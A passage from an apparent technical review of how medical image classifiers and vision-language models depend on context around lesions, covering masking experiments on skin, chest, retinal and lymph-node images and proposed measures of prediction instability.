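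In the plain-background experiment on ISIC, erasing the background reduced the AUC by 0.113 for networks that saw only the largest box and its surroundings, but by 0.048 for networks that could see the lesion. The background seems to matter much less when the lesion is visible. On the Atlas, however, the two reductions were similar (0.074 and 0.064), perhaps because the program that drew the lesion outlines there made mistakes.

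Sourget and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they also took networks trained on complete X-rays and tested them on partly covered images. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. When the lungs were cut out along their outline, the AUCs for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were near or below chance.

The lungs alone contain plenty of information about effusion, since networks trained on the cut-out lungs had an AUC of at least 0.85. Networks trained on complete images did badly with only the lungs, perhaps because they had never learned to use the lungs properly. But lungs on a black background also look very different from the whole chests in their training images, and the black border can distort what a network detects at the edge of the lungs. Images without the lungs differ less from complete ones.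 When the researchers compared the 1,024 numbers that the network computes for each image, the average similarity to the complete image was 0.90 without the lungs and 0.76 with only the lungs (1 would be a perfect match).

The researchers also enlarged the masks step by step. When they spread the black area outwards from the lungs, the largest drop in AUC for most conditions came only once black covered most of the image. AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the whole image was black. When they started with only the lungs and gradually revealed more around them, the networks did nearly as well as on complete images only after a wide margin was visible. The useful information therefore seems to be spread over much of the image, including areas near the lungs and sometimes the edges of the film.

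These experiments show that a normally trained network can make predictions from the surroundings, but not how much the surroundings affect its predictions when the lungs are visible, as they always are in a hospital. The network might rely mainly on the lungs and fall back on other cues when they are hidden. To find out, researchers would need to change the surroundings while keeping the lungs the same, as in the marker swaps. Training a network on covered images, as Hemelings and colleagues did for glaucoma, makes those images familiar to the network but produces a different model.

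### When the test finds nothing

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 retinal photographs taken with three cameras. The diagnosis was glaucoma, and the region of interest was the optic disc.

| Version used for training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Complete image | 0.68 |
| Disc hidden along its outline | 0.58 |
| Disc hidden with a box | 0.44 |
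| Only the disc visible | 0.78 |
| Only a box around the disc visible | 0.64 |

The networks did best with the disc and were close to chance without it, which is roughly what we would expect from networks that don't use shortcuts.

These results call for caution because the collection is small and the networks weren't very good even with complete images. Hemelings and colleagues' models did much better than these networks when the disc was hidden, so these networks may have failed to learn to use the information in the rest of the retina.

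The second reason is that a shortcut can lie inside the region of interest. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, although the cup-to-disc ratio is. To test whether the networks used disc size, the researchers enlarged the masks for the glaucoma images but not for the healthy ones. The smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0 for the networks trained on the disc alone.

Enlarging the visible area also reveals a ring of retina, so the networks might have responded to the ring rather than the size. But for networks trained without the disc, the AUC also rose, up to a point, when the researchers enlarged the black patch covering it. The larger patch added only black, so its size must have mattered. Doctors seem to have a similar weakness. Sourget and colleagues cite evidence that they more often mistake small discs with glaucoma for healthy ones, and large healthy discs for ones with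 glaucoma.

Hiding the disc couldn't have revealed this problem. If a network uses the wrong property of the right organ, covering the organ removes the shortcut along with the real evidence, and the network appears to be working as intended.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model gives written answers to written questions about an image and, unlike the classifiers above, can decline to make a diagnosis. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google, what the condition was. It declined in only 12% of cases. In the rest it made a diagnosis, by default basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt asked it to describe the lesion's location, type, shape, colour and texture before answering, it declined in 72% of cases.

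This failure differs from that of the skin and chest classifiers. A network that reaches an AUC of 0.71 when a black box hides the lesion is still getting information from the image, whereas a model that gives every patient the same diagnosis would have an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. MedGemma-4B also overdiagnosed basal cell carcinoma when it could see the lesion, and gave that diagnosis to nearly all cases of lupus in one collection. The 88% therefore mostly shows that the model has a default answer, and is weak evidence of whether it uses the surrounding skin.

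The wording of the question probably matters too. With the standard prompts, the model had to choose the most likely condition from a list that didn't include "cannot tell", so a model that follows instructions would tend to pick something. That can't fully explain the result, because the prompt requesting a description didn't offer that option either. After failing to describe a lesion, a model may be more likely to detect that none is visible. To judge whether the description prompt is an improvement, we'd also need to know how often it makes the model decline when the lesion is visible.

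Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the model's attention went to the image. Attention here means the internal weights that determine which parts of the input affect each word. On one set of skin images, the image received 2.85% of the attention with the standard prompt and 3.98% with the description. They acknowledge that proving the model relies on the image would take further controlled experiments.

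Another way to check a correct answer is to ask the model for its evidence. In *Towards Clinically Interpretable Ophthalmic VQA via Spatially-Grounded Lesion Evidence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o correctly answered 40% of a sample of 100 single-choice questions about retinal photographs, but scored only 5.1% for naming the type of lesion and 0.5% for naming its location. This is only indirect evidence that a model can answer without using the lesion, because the study didn't hide any lesions and a model might respond to a lesion that it can't name in the required format.

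Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced the whole image instead of covering the lesion. They asked four models the same 400 medical questions with the real image, a version cut into patches and shuffled, a plain grey image, and no image. All four were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model. Two had further training on medical questions through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The fourth, CORAL, was also rewarded for changing its answer when the researchers swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer.

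| Model | Real image | Shuffled | Grey | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.5% | 43.8% | 43.5% | 34.5% |
| Further trained on text questions | 56.3% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| Further trained on image questions | 58.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

The model trained on image questions lost only four percentage points of accuracy when it had no image, so the real image made little difference. This drop contradicts the paper's description of the model's accuracy as peaking without an image. The original model scored nine points higher with a grey rectangle than with no image, although the rectangle contains no medical information, so an empty image and a missing image are not interchangeable as controls.

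CORAL had the highest accuracy. It was wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one on 6% of questions, down from 14% for the original model. However, it kept the same answer after shuffling on 70% of questions, compared with 52% for the original, so by that measure it depended on the image less.

In a separate test, which didn't include CORAL, swapping the image for its nearest match lowered models' accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Some of this difference may be because the models had less accuracy to lose on medical questions.

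When a model answers correctly without any image, the cue is in the question or in what the model learned in training about common answers, not in the tissue around the lesion. Researchers who hide lesions from vision-language models should also ask the same questions without the image. Only accuracy above the level they measure without it can come from the surrounding tissue or the mask over the lesion.

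## What happened when the context around tumour tissue was shrunk

Covering the lungs or the optic disc shows what a network can do without the region of interest. Tomaszewska and colleagues ran the opposite experiment on lymph-node tissue, keeping the region of interest and gradually removing its surroundings. If the diagnosis depends on the region of interest, it shouldn't change much. Their study, presented at a workshop in 2023, is small, but it seems to be the most direct evidence about context size so far.

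### Patches labelled by their centre

Breast cancer often spreads first to the lymph nodes, so pathologists examine thin slices of these nodes under a microscope. Camelyon16 is a public collection of 400 such slides from two medical centres. Veeling, Linmans and colleagues cut 327,680 square patches from these slides to make the PatchCamelyon dataset, described in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018). Each patch is 96 pixels wide, which is about 93 micrometres of tissue at 0.972 micrometres per pixel. The central 32-pixel square, about 31 micrometres wide, determines the patch's label.

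The central square takes up (32/96)² = 1/9 of the patch. The data set includes the surrounding tissue so that developers can build convolutional networks without the usual zero-padding at the image edges. PatchCamelyon wasn't designed to test context, but it suits the purpose well because its labelling rule sets an exact boundary between the region of interest and the context, so nobody has to judge what belongs in each.

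The patches aren't typical of lymph nodes, though. Half of them are positive, and Veeling and colleagues selected them by hard-negative mining, which favours normal patches that a network tends to mistake for tumour. The centre may therefore be more ambiguous than in an ordinary patch, which would make the surroundings more useful.

### The black border and the six networks

Tomaszewska and colleagues took networks trained on complete patches and tested them on PatchCamelyon's test set, after removing duplicate images. They then added the black border and widened it until only the central square was visible. At context size s, the visible square is 32 + 2s pixels wide and fills ((32 + 2s)/96)² of the patch, which is 69% at a context size of 24 pixels, 25% at 8 and 11% at 0. A border one pixel wide covers only 4% of the patch.

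Two of the six networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, are convolutional. They came pretrained from TIAToolbox, an open-source library for analysing tissue images. TIAToolbox's *Pretrained Neural Network Models* lists their input size as 96 × 96 pixels.

The other four are transformers, which divide an image into small squares and compute how the squares relate to one another. All four had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Swin and supViT were trained on labelled photographs, MoCo by matching altered copies of the same photograph, and MAE by filling in hidden parts of photographs. SupViT, MoCo and MAE share one architecture, the vision transformer, and differ in this first training. The researchers then enlarged each of PatchCamelyon's 262,144 training patches to 224 pixels and trained all four models on them for five passes.

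The table gives the scores with the full context visible. Precision is the share of patches flagged as tumour that really are positive. The last column is the consistency rate, the share of patches whose predicted class stayed the same at every context size.

| Network | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.8786 | 0.9396 | 0.7754 | 0.9477 | 54.66% |
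| DenseNet121 | 0.8941 | 0.9498 | 0.8029 | 0.9904 | 52.39% |
| Swin | 0.9172 | 0.9680 | 0.8405 | 0.9716 | 72.41% |
| supViT | 0.9160 | 0.9514 | 0.8537 | 0.9734 | 69.06% |
| MAE | 0.9173 | 0.9513 | 0.8568 | 0.9746 | 60.76% |
| MoCo | 0.9143 | 0.9617 | 0.8397 | 0.9708 | 58.20% |

### Missed tumours

Shrinking the context reduced recall most. The smallest drops were 0.40 for DenseNet121 and 0.41 for Swin, which left their recall at about 0.40 and 0.43. At their lowest points, all six networks missed more than half of the tumour patches, although the square that determined the label was still fully visible.

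MoCo's recall started at 0.8397 and fell by 0.84 after rounding, leaving at most 0.005. Of every 1,000 tumour patches, it found about 840 with the full context and no more than 5 with the centre alone. Its precision rose by 0.016 over the same range, to about 0.98. Precision depends only on the patches a network flags, so a network that flags a few obvious tumours and misses the rest can have almost perfect precision. Precision was fairly stable in the other networks too, with the largest falls in DenseNet121 (0.14) and MAE (0.11).

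The paper also reports a fall of about 0.41 for MoCo when it discusses accuracy and AUC together. That figure can't be right for accuracy. The table's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 44% of the test patches were positive. A network that labelled every patch normal would still classify the other 56% correctly, so MoCo's accuracy can't have fallen by more than about 0.36. The 0.41 presumably refers to the AUC, which would then have ended at about 0.56.

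With an AUC of 0.56, MoCo could hardly tell tumour patches from normal ones, so no threshold would help much. A lower threshold would have restored the recall if the border had lowered all of MoCo's probabilities by a similar amount.

Tomaszewska and colleagues conclude that context is important at prediction time. But none of the six networks had trained on patches with black borders, and the researchers didn't train any that way for comparison. A patch with only its centre visible is 89% black, so it differed from the training images in its black border as well as in its missing tissue.

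Two details suggest that the border caused part of the drop in performance. DenseNet121's precision dropped significantly when the researchers had covered only a little of the context. ResNet18's accuracy and recall fell to a low point at a context size of about 24 pixels, then rose to a local peak at about 8, where much more tissue was hidden. If missing tissue were the only cause, hiding more of it shouldn't have improved the results. The outer tissue could also have led ResNet18 to wrong predictions, but it would have to do so in a similar way across much of the test set.

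### A doubtful AUC for DenseNet121

DenseNet121's reference AUC of 0.9904 is by far the highest in the table, even though all four transformers had better accuracy. The other scores make it very unlikely that the cause is a badly chosen threshold, which could give a network mediocre accuracy despite a high AUC.

At a threshold of 0.5, DenseNet121 missed 19.7% of the tumour patches and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 3.4% of the normal ones. Every missed tumour patch therefore scored lower than every wrongly flagged normal patch. These wrongly ordered pairs make up 0.197 × 0.034, or about 0.7%, of all tumour-normal pairs, so the AUC can't exceed 0.993.

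An AUC of 0.9904 would mean that 0.96% of all pairs are in the wrong order, which is only about 1.5 times this minimum. For the other five networks, the share of pairs in the wrong order is five to eight times the minimum. At that ratio, DenseNet121 would have an AUC between 0.95 and 0.97. This range also agrees with the original benchmark, in which Veeling and colleagues tested six small DenseNets and found accuracies of 87% to 90% and AUCs of 0.945 to 0.963.

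The 0.9904 is probably a misprint or a mistake in the calculation. An error here would distort the size of DenseNet121's fall in AUC but wouldn't affect its recall or the stability of its predictions.

### How many predictions changed

DenseNet121 changed its predicted class at least once for 47.6% of the patches, while Swin, the most consistent network, did so for 27.6%. Consistency doesn't measure accuracy, since a network that classified every patch as normal would have a consistency rate of 100%.

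MoCo changed its prediction for 42% of the patches as the context shrank, mostly because it shifted towards predicting "normal". It classified about 39% of the patches as tumour with the full context but almost none with the centre alone, so nearly all of that 39% must have changed class at some point.

Recall fell by almost the same amount for DenseNet121 and Swin. Because 44% of the patches were positive, a fall of 0.4 means that about 18% of all patches went from correctly flagged to missed. Up to another 30% of patches changed in some other way for DenseNet121, compared with up to 10% for Swin. Many of these patches may have changed class and then changed back. Two networks with similar falls in recall can therefore differ greatly in how stable their predictions are as the context shrinks.

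Some of that difference comes from how the researchers tested the networks. They shrank the context one pixel at a time for the convolutional networks, but in steps of about three original pixels for the transformers, because the enlarged patches made finer matching awkward. A convolutional network could therefore change its prediction up to 31 times, but a transformer only 10 times. Suppose a network classifies a patch as tumour at every context size except 20. With single-pixel steps, the prediction changes twice. A test that jumps from 21 to 18 misses both changes and records the prediction as consistent.

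The comparison of consistency rates is therefore biased in favour of the transformers over the convolutional networks, though by how much is unclear. Recalculating the convolutional networks' rates from every third context size would show the size of the bias, and the researchers have published their code. The comparison among the four transformers doesn't have this problem, so the gap between Swin (72.41%) and MoCo (58.20%) is easier to trust. But each rate comes from one trained network, and a second training run might have given a different figure.

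### Swinging images

Tomaszewska and colleagues call a patch a swinging image if its predicted class changes more than once. The patches that swung most often in DenseNet121 had probabilities close to 0.5, where a move from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the predicted class, so most of these flips probably involved small changes in the network's output. For one patch, however, the probability of tumour began above 0.8, fell as the context shrank, and then moved back and forth across the threshold.

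Few patches changed class many times. In DenseNet121, only four patches changed class at more than half of the context sizes. In MAE, four patches changed at least nine times out of a possible ten, and in supViT one did. In supViT and Swin, the number of patches fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional class change.

Some of the swings in the six networks' predictions could be general unsteadiness that any small alteration to the image would trigger. Veeling and colleagues found that rotating or mirroring the input, which removes no tissue, made the predictions of standard convolutional networks trained on tissue images fluctuate erratically. Their DenseNet, designed to take account of these symmetries, gave steadier predictions. It would help to know how often the six networks change their predictions when all of the tissue stays visible.

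The researchers also counted the swinging images that pairs of networks had in common. ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shared 4,822, which is at least 15% of the test set. Among the transformers, Swin and MAE shared the most (1,176), and supViT and MoCo the fewest (502). The researchers infer that the two convolutional networks are much more alike than the transformers, even though three of the transformers have the same architecture.

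The counts are weak evidence that the same patches produce unstable predictions in both networks. The convolutional networks' predictions had three times as many chances to flip, so there were probably more images with swinging predictions that could overlap. If two networks' predictions each swing on 40% of patches, the overlap expected by chance is 16% of the test set. We'd need the total for each network to calculate the overlap expected by chance and compare it with the observed overlap.

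### When predictions changed, and in which direction

For patches whose predicted class changed only once, the researchers recorded the context size at which this happened. In DenseNet121, and even more clearly in ResNet18, these changes clustered where the researchers had covered either very little of the context or nearly all of it. In supViT and MAE, the number of changes rose mostly when little context was left.

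Missing tissue is a plausible explanation for the cluster at small context sizes, because the border then covers cells right next to the labelled square. It is a weaker explanation for the cluster at large context sizes, because the first few rings are about 30 micrometres from the labelled square and cover a small share of the patch. The convolutional networks seem more likely to have been reacting to the appearance of a black frame.

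Shrinking the context can change a prediction in four ways. When a false alarm became a correct "normal", Tomaszewska and colleagues suspect that the border had covered tumour in the outer region. When a missed tumour became a correct detection, they suggest that normal tissue around the centre had pushed the prediction towards "normal" until the border covered it. They regard this behaviour as undesirable.

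They find the other two directions harder to explain, and mention only that the border may have hidden tissue structure or spatial relationships that mattered. One of these, from a correct detection to a missed tumour, must be very common, because it causes the fall in recall. The other, from a correct "normal" to a false alarm, was rare in ResNet18, where at most 11 patches changed this way at any one moderate context size.

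These readings are guesses about what the patches contain, and no pathologist has checked them. The researchers say it would be interesting to show a pathologist the images whose predictions swung. Much of the checking could be done without one, because Camelyon16 includes outlines of tumours. If the explanation for the false alarms is right, the patches that changed from a false alarm to a correct "normal" should contain tumour in the outer region much more often than other normal patches do.

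### Why would the surroundings help at all?

A network that classified the central square perfectly would gain nothing from the rest of the patch. The networks did much better with the full context, and there are several competing explanations for this.

Tumours grow in clumps, so tumour on every side can help classify an ambiguous centre. In *Deep spatial context*, Tomaszewska, Hoang and colleagues (2024) studied how strongly neighbouring areas are related in Camelyon16. They used models that divide a slide into patches and give each patch an attention score, which determines its weight in the diagnosis. They tried to predict a patch's score from its own features, then added its neighbours' features. Adding the neighbours improved the prediction more in tumours than in normal tissue, and the benefit shrank as they included more distant neighbours.

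This fits the idea that nearby tissue is informative around a tumour, but the support is indirect because the study predicted attention scores rather than diagnoses. It also compared whole patches with each other instead of the centre and margin of a single patch.

Another possible explanation is the labelling rule. A square 31 micrometres wide has room for only a few tumour cells, and one pixel of tumour is enough for a positive label. If a tumour cell only just reaches into the square, most of the cell lies in the context, so the border hides most of the evidence for the label. Researchers could test this by sorting the positive patches by how much of the central square is tumour. If this explanation is right, the missed tumours should mostly be patches in which tumour barely enters the square.

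Surrounding tissue can also carry information about a disease without containing diseased cells, for example because it reacts to a nearby tumour. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) tested this in the brain and spinal cord, using 245 slides of reactive tissue that pathologists normally regard as non-diagnostic. It predicted the patients' diagnoses better than chance with four pathology encoders, even after restricting the comparisons to remove a confound related to how the samples were taken. Lymph nodes may behave differently, and a 31-micrometre margin contains little tissue in which such a reaction could show.

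The last possibility is that the surroundings help very little and the black border harms performance. The networks might do well enough on the central square if the rest of the image resembled their training images.

None of the first three explanations can account for MoCo's low recall. Tumours are often much wider than 31 micrometres, so many positive patches must have a centre full of tumour, which stayed visible throughout. With a recall below 0.005, MoCo missed practically all of these too. The border must have disrupted MoCo badly, and probably the convolutional networks to some extent. For the steadier Swin and supViT, lost information may explain more of the fall. Training a separate network for each context size, with the same border, would show how much. If recall with only the centre visible returned to about 0.8, the surroundings would have contributed little.

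### Newer pathology encoders

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on the pathology encoders of 2025 and 2026, so the results cover six networks from 2023 or earlier on one data set. A replication wouldn't be difficult, because the original code is public and kaiko.ai's documentation page *PatchCamelyon* describes the data set as a ready-made benchmark with fixed training and test sets.

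Several related studies did not run the same test. *CytoFormer* varied the width of the crop around a cell, which also changed the magnification. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested six encoders on collections that included Camelyon16, but it examined hospital bias rather than context size. *Not seeing the trees for the forest* (Fourkioti, De Vries and colleagues, 2025) gave networks access to neighbouring tiles, each containing 10 to 50 cells. More context generally improved accuracy but sometimes led to misclassification.

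*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test. Atypical lesions fall between harmless growths and early cancer, and pathologists often disagree about them. The team used four current encoders (Virchow2, H-optimus-1, UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath) on BRACS, a collection of 547 breast slides. They trained a model that combines the features of all the patches in a slide, then gave it only the patches inside the outlines experts had drawn around the lesions. This removes the surrounding context without blacking out any of the image, because such a model accepts any number of patches.

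Removing the context this way made the model better at separating benign from atypical lesions, but not at three finer distinctions involving atypical lesions. In another experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on the outlined regions plus a ring of surrounding tissue one patch wide. The ring didn't help, even though it was wider than a PatchCamelyon patch.

These results differ from the PatchCamelyon ones, but the tasks differ too. The outlines in BRACS enclose whole lesions, whereas PatchCamelyon's central square can cut through a single cell. The outlines also gave the slide model the lesion's location, which helps when the lesion covers a tiny part of the slide (a median of 0.17% for atypical lesions). The classifiers averaged features over each region, so adding a ring of tissue may have diluted the lesion's features as well as supplying context.

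Hernandez and colleagues also inserted features from flat epithelial atypia, one of the atypical lesions, into benign slides. The same lesion affected the model's output less when there was more benign tissue in the background, so models built on current encoders can also be sensitive to the amount of tissue around a lesion.

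## How to measure instability across context sizes

A prediction that barely crosses the decision threshold lowers the consistency rate that Tomaszewska and colleagues reported as much as a fall in the probability of tumour from 0.95 to 0.10 does. Several measures are needed to distinguish such cases, but all can be calculated from the same list of probabilities.

### Following an image through the sizes

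Let p(x, s) be the probability of disease that a model gives image x at context size s. The researcher chooses a threshold t and a grid of sizes from largest to smallest, s₀, s₁, …, s_K. The predicted class at size s is "diseased" if p(x, s) is above t and "normal" otherwise. Four measures describe a single image:

- The flip count is the number of neighbouring sizes between which the predicted class changes.
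- The first-flip size is the size at which the class first differs from the class at the size before it.
- The net change is the last probability minus the first, p(x, s_K) − p(x, s₀).
- The total variation is the sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring sizes, |p(x, s₁) − p(x, s₀)| + … + |p(x, s_K) − p(x, s_K−1)|.

The consistency rate is the share of images in the whole test set with a flip count of zero, and the share of swinging images is the share with a flip count of two or more.

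Here are four invented images, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Image | p at 32 | p at 24 | p at 16 | p at 8 | p at 0 | Flips | Net change | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 3 | −0.35 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 4 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

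The prediction for image A starts as diseased, changes to normal at 24 pixels, returns to diseased at 16 and changes to normal again at 8. Its first-flip size is 24, and its total variation is 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.55. Total variation equals the size of the net change when the probability moves in only one direction, as in B and C. It is larger in A because the probability rose by 0.10 at one step while falling overall.

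Only B keeps one class throughout, so the consistency rate is 25%. A and D are swinging images, so their share is 50%.

### Which sizes to test

If the researcher tests only sizes 32, 16 and 0, image A has probabilities of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.35. It flips once instead of three times, and its first-flip size moves from 24 to 0. Image D no longer flips. The consistency rate doubles to 50% and the share of swinging images falls to zero, although the model and the images are the same.

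With two classes, the prediction flips an odd number of times if it differs between the smallest and largest context sizes, and an even number of times if it is the same at both. Leaving out sizes in between therefore hides flips in pairs. A grid that includes both the smallest and largest sizes will always show that image C is inconsistent, because its predictions at those sizes differ, but it can miss the flips in image D, where they match.

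Dividing by the number of steps doesn't solve the problem. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) defined "flip probability" as the share of pairs of neighbouring frames between which the predicted class changes. They used everyday photographs that they gradually moved, rotated or brightened over some 30 frames. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) applies the same measure to three medical models. For image C, the flip probability rises from 1/4 on the full grid to 1/2 on the short one, while for image D it falls from 1 to 0.

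Tomaszewska and colleagues tested the transformers at about a third as many sizes as the convolutional networks, so they multiplied the transformers' flip counts by three to plot the two together. A patch that changed class once then appears to have changed three times, so the correction is wrong for the simplest cases. It's safer to compare models only at sizes they all share, measured in the same units of tissue. A published result should list those sizes and the threshold. At the 20.9% threshold that Young and colleagues used for one set of skin photographs, images A and D would never flip, and the consistency rate would be 75%.

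The result also depends on which prediction is used as the reference. For image C, the prediction changes in one of four comparisons between neighbouring sizes, but in three of four comparisons between a smaller size and the full image, because it stays "normal" after the flip. The first rate measures how often the diagnosis switches between neighbouring sizes, and the second measures how often a cropped image gets a different diagnosis from the full one.

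### Borderline flips and confident reversals

Image D has the most flips but the smallest total variation, while image C has only one flip but by far the largest total variation. C is more worrying because its predicted probability of disease goes from near 1 to near 0. D's flips still matter if the software shows only the predicted class, because the doctor can't see that the probabilities were close to the decision threshold.

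One way to separate these cases is to set a band around the threshold, say from 0.4 to 0.6, and count a confident reversal only when the probability passes from one side of the band to the other. Image A then has one reversal instead of three flips, image C has one, and image D has none.

Whether a prediction changes class when a tissue image is rotated depends on how close it is to the threshold. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) tested nine encoders trained on tissue and six trained on general images. They made eight versions of each patch, four rotations and their mirror images, and compared the prediction for the original with the prediction averaged over all eight. The two agreed for 97.0% of patches with the tissue encoders and 91.2% with the general ones.

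Rotating a patch moved its features by nearly the same amount in both groups of encoders (average similarity between versions was 0.953 and 0.942), which suggests that the tissue encoders had not learned to ignore orientation. The tissue encoders placed more patches far from the boundary between classes, so a movement of the same size changed fewer predictions. Distance from the boundary predicted which patches would flip with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.57 and 0.59 for the two measures of how far the features moved.

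Part of this is true by definition, since a prediction flips when its score crosses the decision boundary. Surprisingly, though, the amount of movement mattered very little. It might matter more when context size changes, because shrinking the context removes tissue and rotation doesn't. Still, a model could have a low flip rate because it gives few borderline scores, even if its scores change a lot with the surroundings. Reporting total variation alongside the flip count would help to show whether this is happening.

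Total variation also has a weakness, which is that it adds up small, meaningless changes. On a grid with 31 steps, changes of 0.01 at each step total 0.31, more than image B's steady decline. Comparing total variation with the net change shows how much of the movement was back and forth.

### Consistent but useless

A model that always answers "normal" is perfectly consistent but misses every patient with the disease, so ranking models by consistency alone would put it first.

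Reporting accuracy alongside the consistency rate only partly fixes this, because both can be high when a model does badly on diseased cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images show disease. A model that always answers "normal" is right 90% of the time and never changes its prediction. Another model might keep its prediction for all 900 healthy images but change it for 50 of the diseased ones. Its consistency rate is 95%, even though its predictions changed for half of the diseased cases. Researchers should therefore report prediction changes separately for diseased and healthy cases, along with recall at each context size.

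The direction of the flips also matters. Young and colleagues sorted skin lesions into four groups: always right, always wrong, right on the original photograph but wrong on an altered one, and wrong on the original but right on an altered one. Always-wrong lesions count towards a high consistency rate. For context sizes, researchers could report the share of diseased images that a model classifies correctly at every size, and the same share for healthy images. A model that always gives the same answer would score zero on one of the two, and images classified correctly at only some sizes wouldn't count towards either.

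A prediction should sometimes change. *ModaLens* (2026) tests medical vision-language models by swapping the image and asking about the same finding. A separate classifier determines whether the finding differs between the two images. Under one version of the classifier's rule, models without a written report changed their answer in 31% of trials where the finding had changed and in 14% where it hadn't. With a report, the figures were 7% and 4%. Adding the report made the models' answers more consistent, but mainly because they responded less to the image.

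Separating expected from unexpected flips is harder when the context shrinks, because the lesion stays the same but the evidence around it may change. *ModaLens* calculates its margins of error by resampling whole patients instead of single trials. Context experiments need a similar method because patches from one slide resemble each other. A thousand patches from ten slides therefore contain much less independent information than a thousand patches from a thousand slides.

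### Measures from chest X-rays

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines framing sensitivity as how much a prediction depends on the surroundings when the diagnostic evidence is unchanged. The paper proposes two measures of it and tests them on networks that classify X-rays as COVID-19, other lung opacity, viral pneumonia or normal.

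Augmentation inconsistency is a flip rate under small rotations. For each X-ray, the researchers make T rotated copies and calculate the share whose predicted class differs from that of the original:

AI(x) = (number of rotated copies with a different predicted class) / T

They then average this over all X-rays. With ordinary training, the nine networks in the study scored between 0.111 and 0.143, so roughly one rotated copy in eight got a different diagnosis.

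Rotation turns the lungs along with everything else, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the surroundings. To balance the classes, the researchers also added altered copies of X-rays to the two smallest, COVID-19 and viral pneumonia, including some rotated by 20 degrees. The network may therefore have learned to associate tilt with those two diseases, in which case rotating a normal X-ray could change its prediction.

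The background attention ratio comes from a heatmap made by class activation mapping (CAM). This method multiplies each of the network's feature maps by the weight that the classifier gives it for a particular class and adds up the results. The researchers set negative values to zero, rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge the map to the size of the X-ray. If H(u, v) is the heatmap's value at a pixel and M(u, v) is 1 inside the lungs and 0 outside, then

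E_in = Σ H(u, v) M(u, v)

E_out = Σ H(u, v) (1 − M(u, v))

BAR = E_out / (E_in + E_out)

The original formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The two sums, which the paper calls "energy", are totals of heatmap values. If the values add up to 60 inside the lungs and 40 outside, the ratio is 0.40. DenseNet121 with ordinary training had a ratio of 0.325.

That figure doesn't mean that a third of the diagnosis came from outside the lungs. Setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the class, so a hospital marker that lowers the score for COVID-19 would not appear in the COVID-19 heatmap. Rescaling removes the overall strength of the evidence, so a faint heatmap and a strong one with the same pattern get the same ratio. A small contribution from the margin could decide the diagnosis in a borderline case, while a much larger one might not change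 it in a clear case.

Heatmaps can also highlight the wrong location. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image. Heatmaps from most CAM-based methods could still give that part positive scores. The background attention ratio can therefore be above zero even when the background has no effect on the output.

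The ratio also needs a baseline. If the lungs fill 30% of an X-ray, a completely even heatmap has a ratio of 0.70. The masks outline the lungs, not the lesions, so a heatmap centred on the wrong part of the lung still scores perfectly.

To find out whether the output would change, researchers have to alter the image around the lungs, leave the lungs unchanged, and compare the probabilities before and after. The paper's introduction describes such a test, but neither measure includes it.

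The names of these measures can also be misleading. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published two months later, defines "augmentation inconsistency" as 1 minus the absolute change in the model's output, so a higher value means more consistency. It redefines "framing sensitivity" as the share of the heatmap inside the lungs. The paper first describes low values of both measures as better, then high values.

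By that formula, DenseNet121 with ordinary training scores 0.904 in the follow-up. The first paper reports the same share under another name as 0.675. Both papers use the same collection of X-rays and print identical tables of this network's right and wrong answers, so the network was presumably the same. Without an explanation for the difference, neither figure is a good basis for comparison with other studies.

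### Other reasons why predictions differ

Several other faults can look like instability across context sizes.

Two networks trained in the same way can disagree about the same image. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained a chest X-ray network 50 times, changing only the order of the training images. For a typical X-ray and finding, the highest of the 50 probabilities was about 12 times the lowest. The AUC on a large test set didn't fully reflect this variation. Averaging the predictions of ten networks reduced the variation, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, from 0.543 to 0.169.

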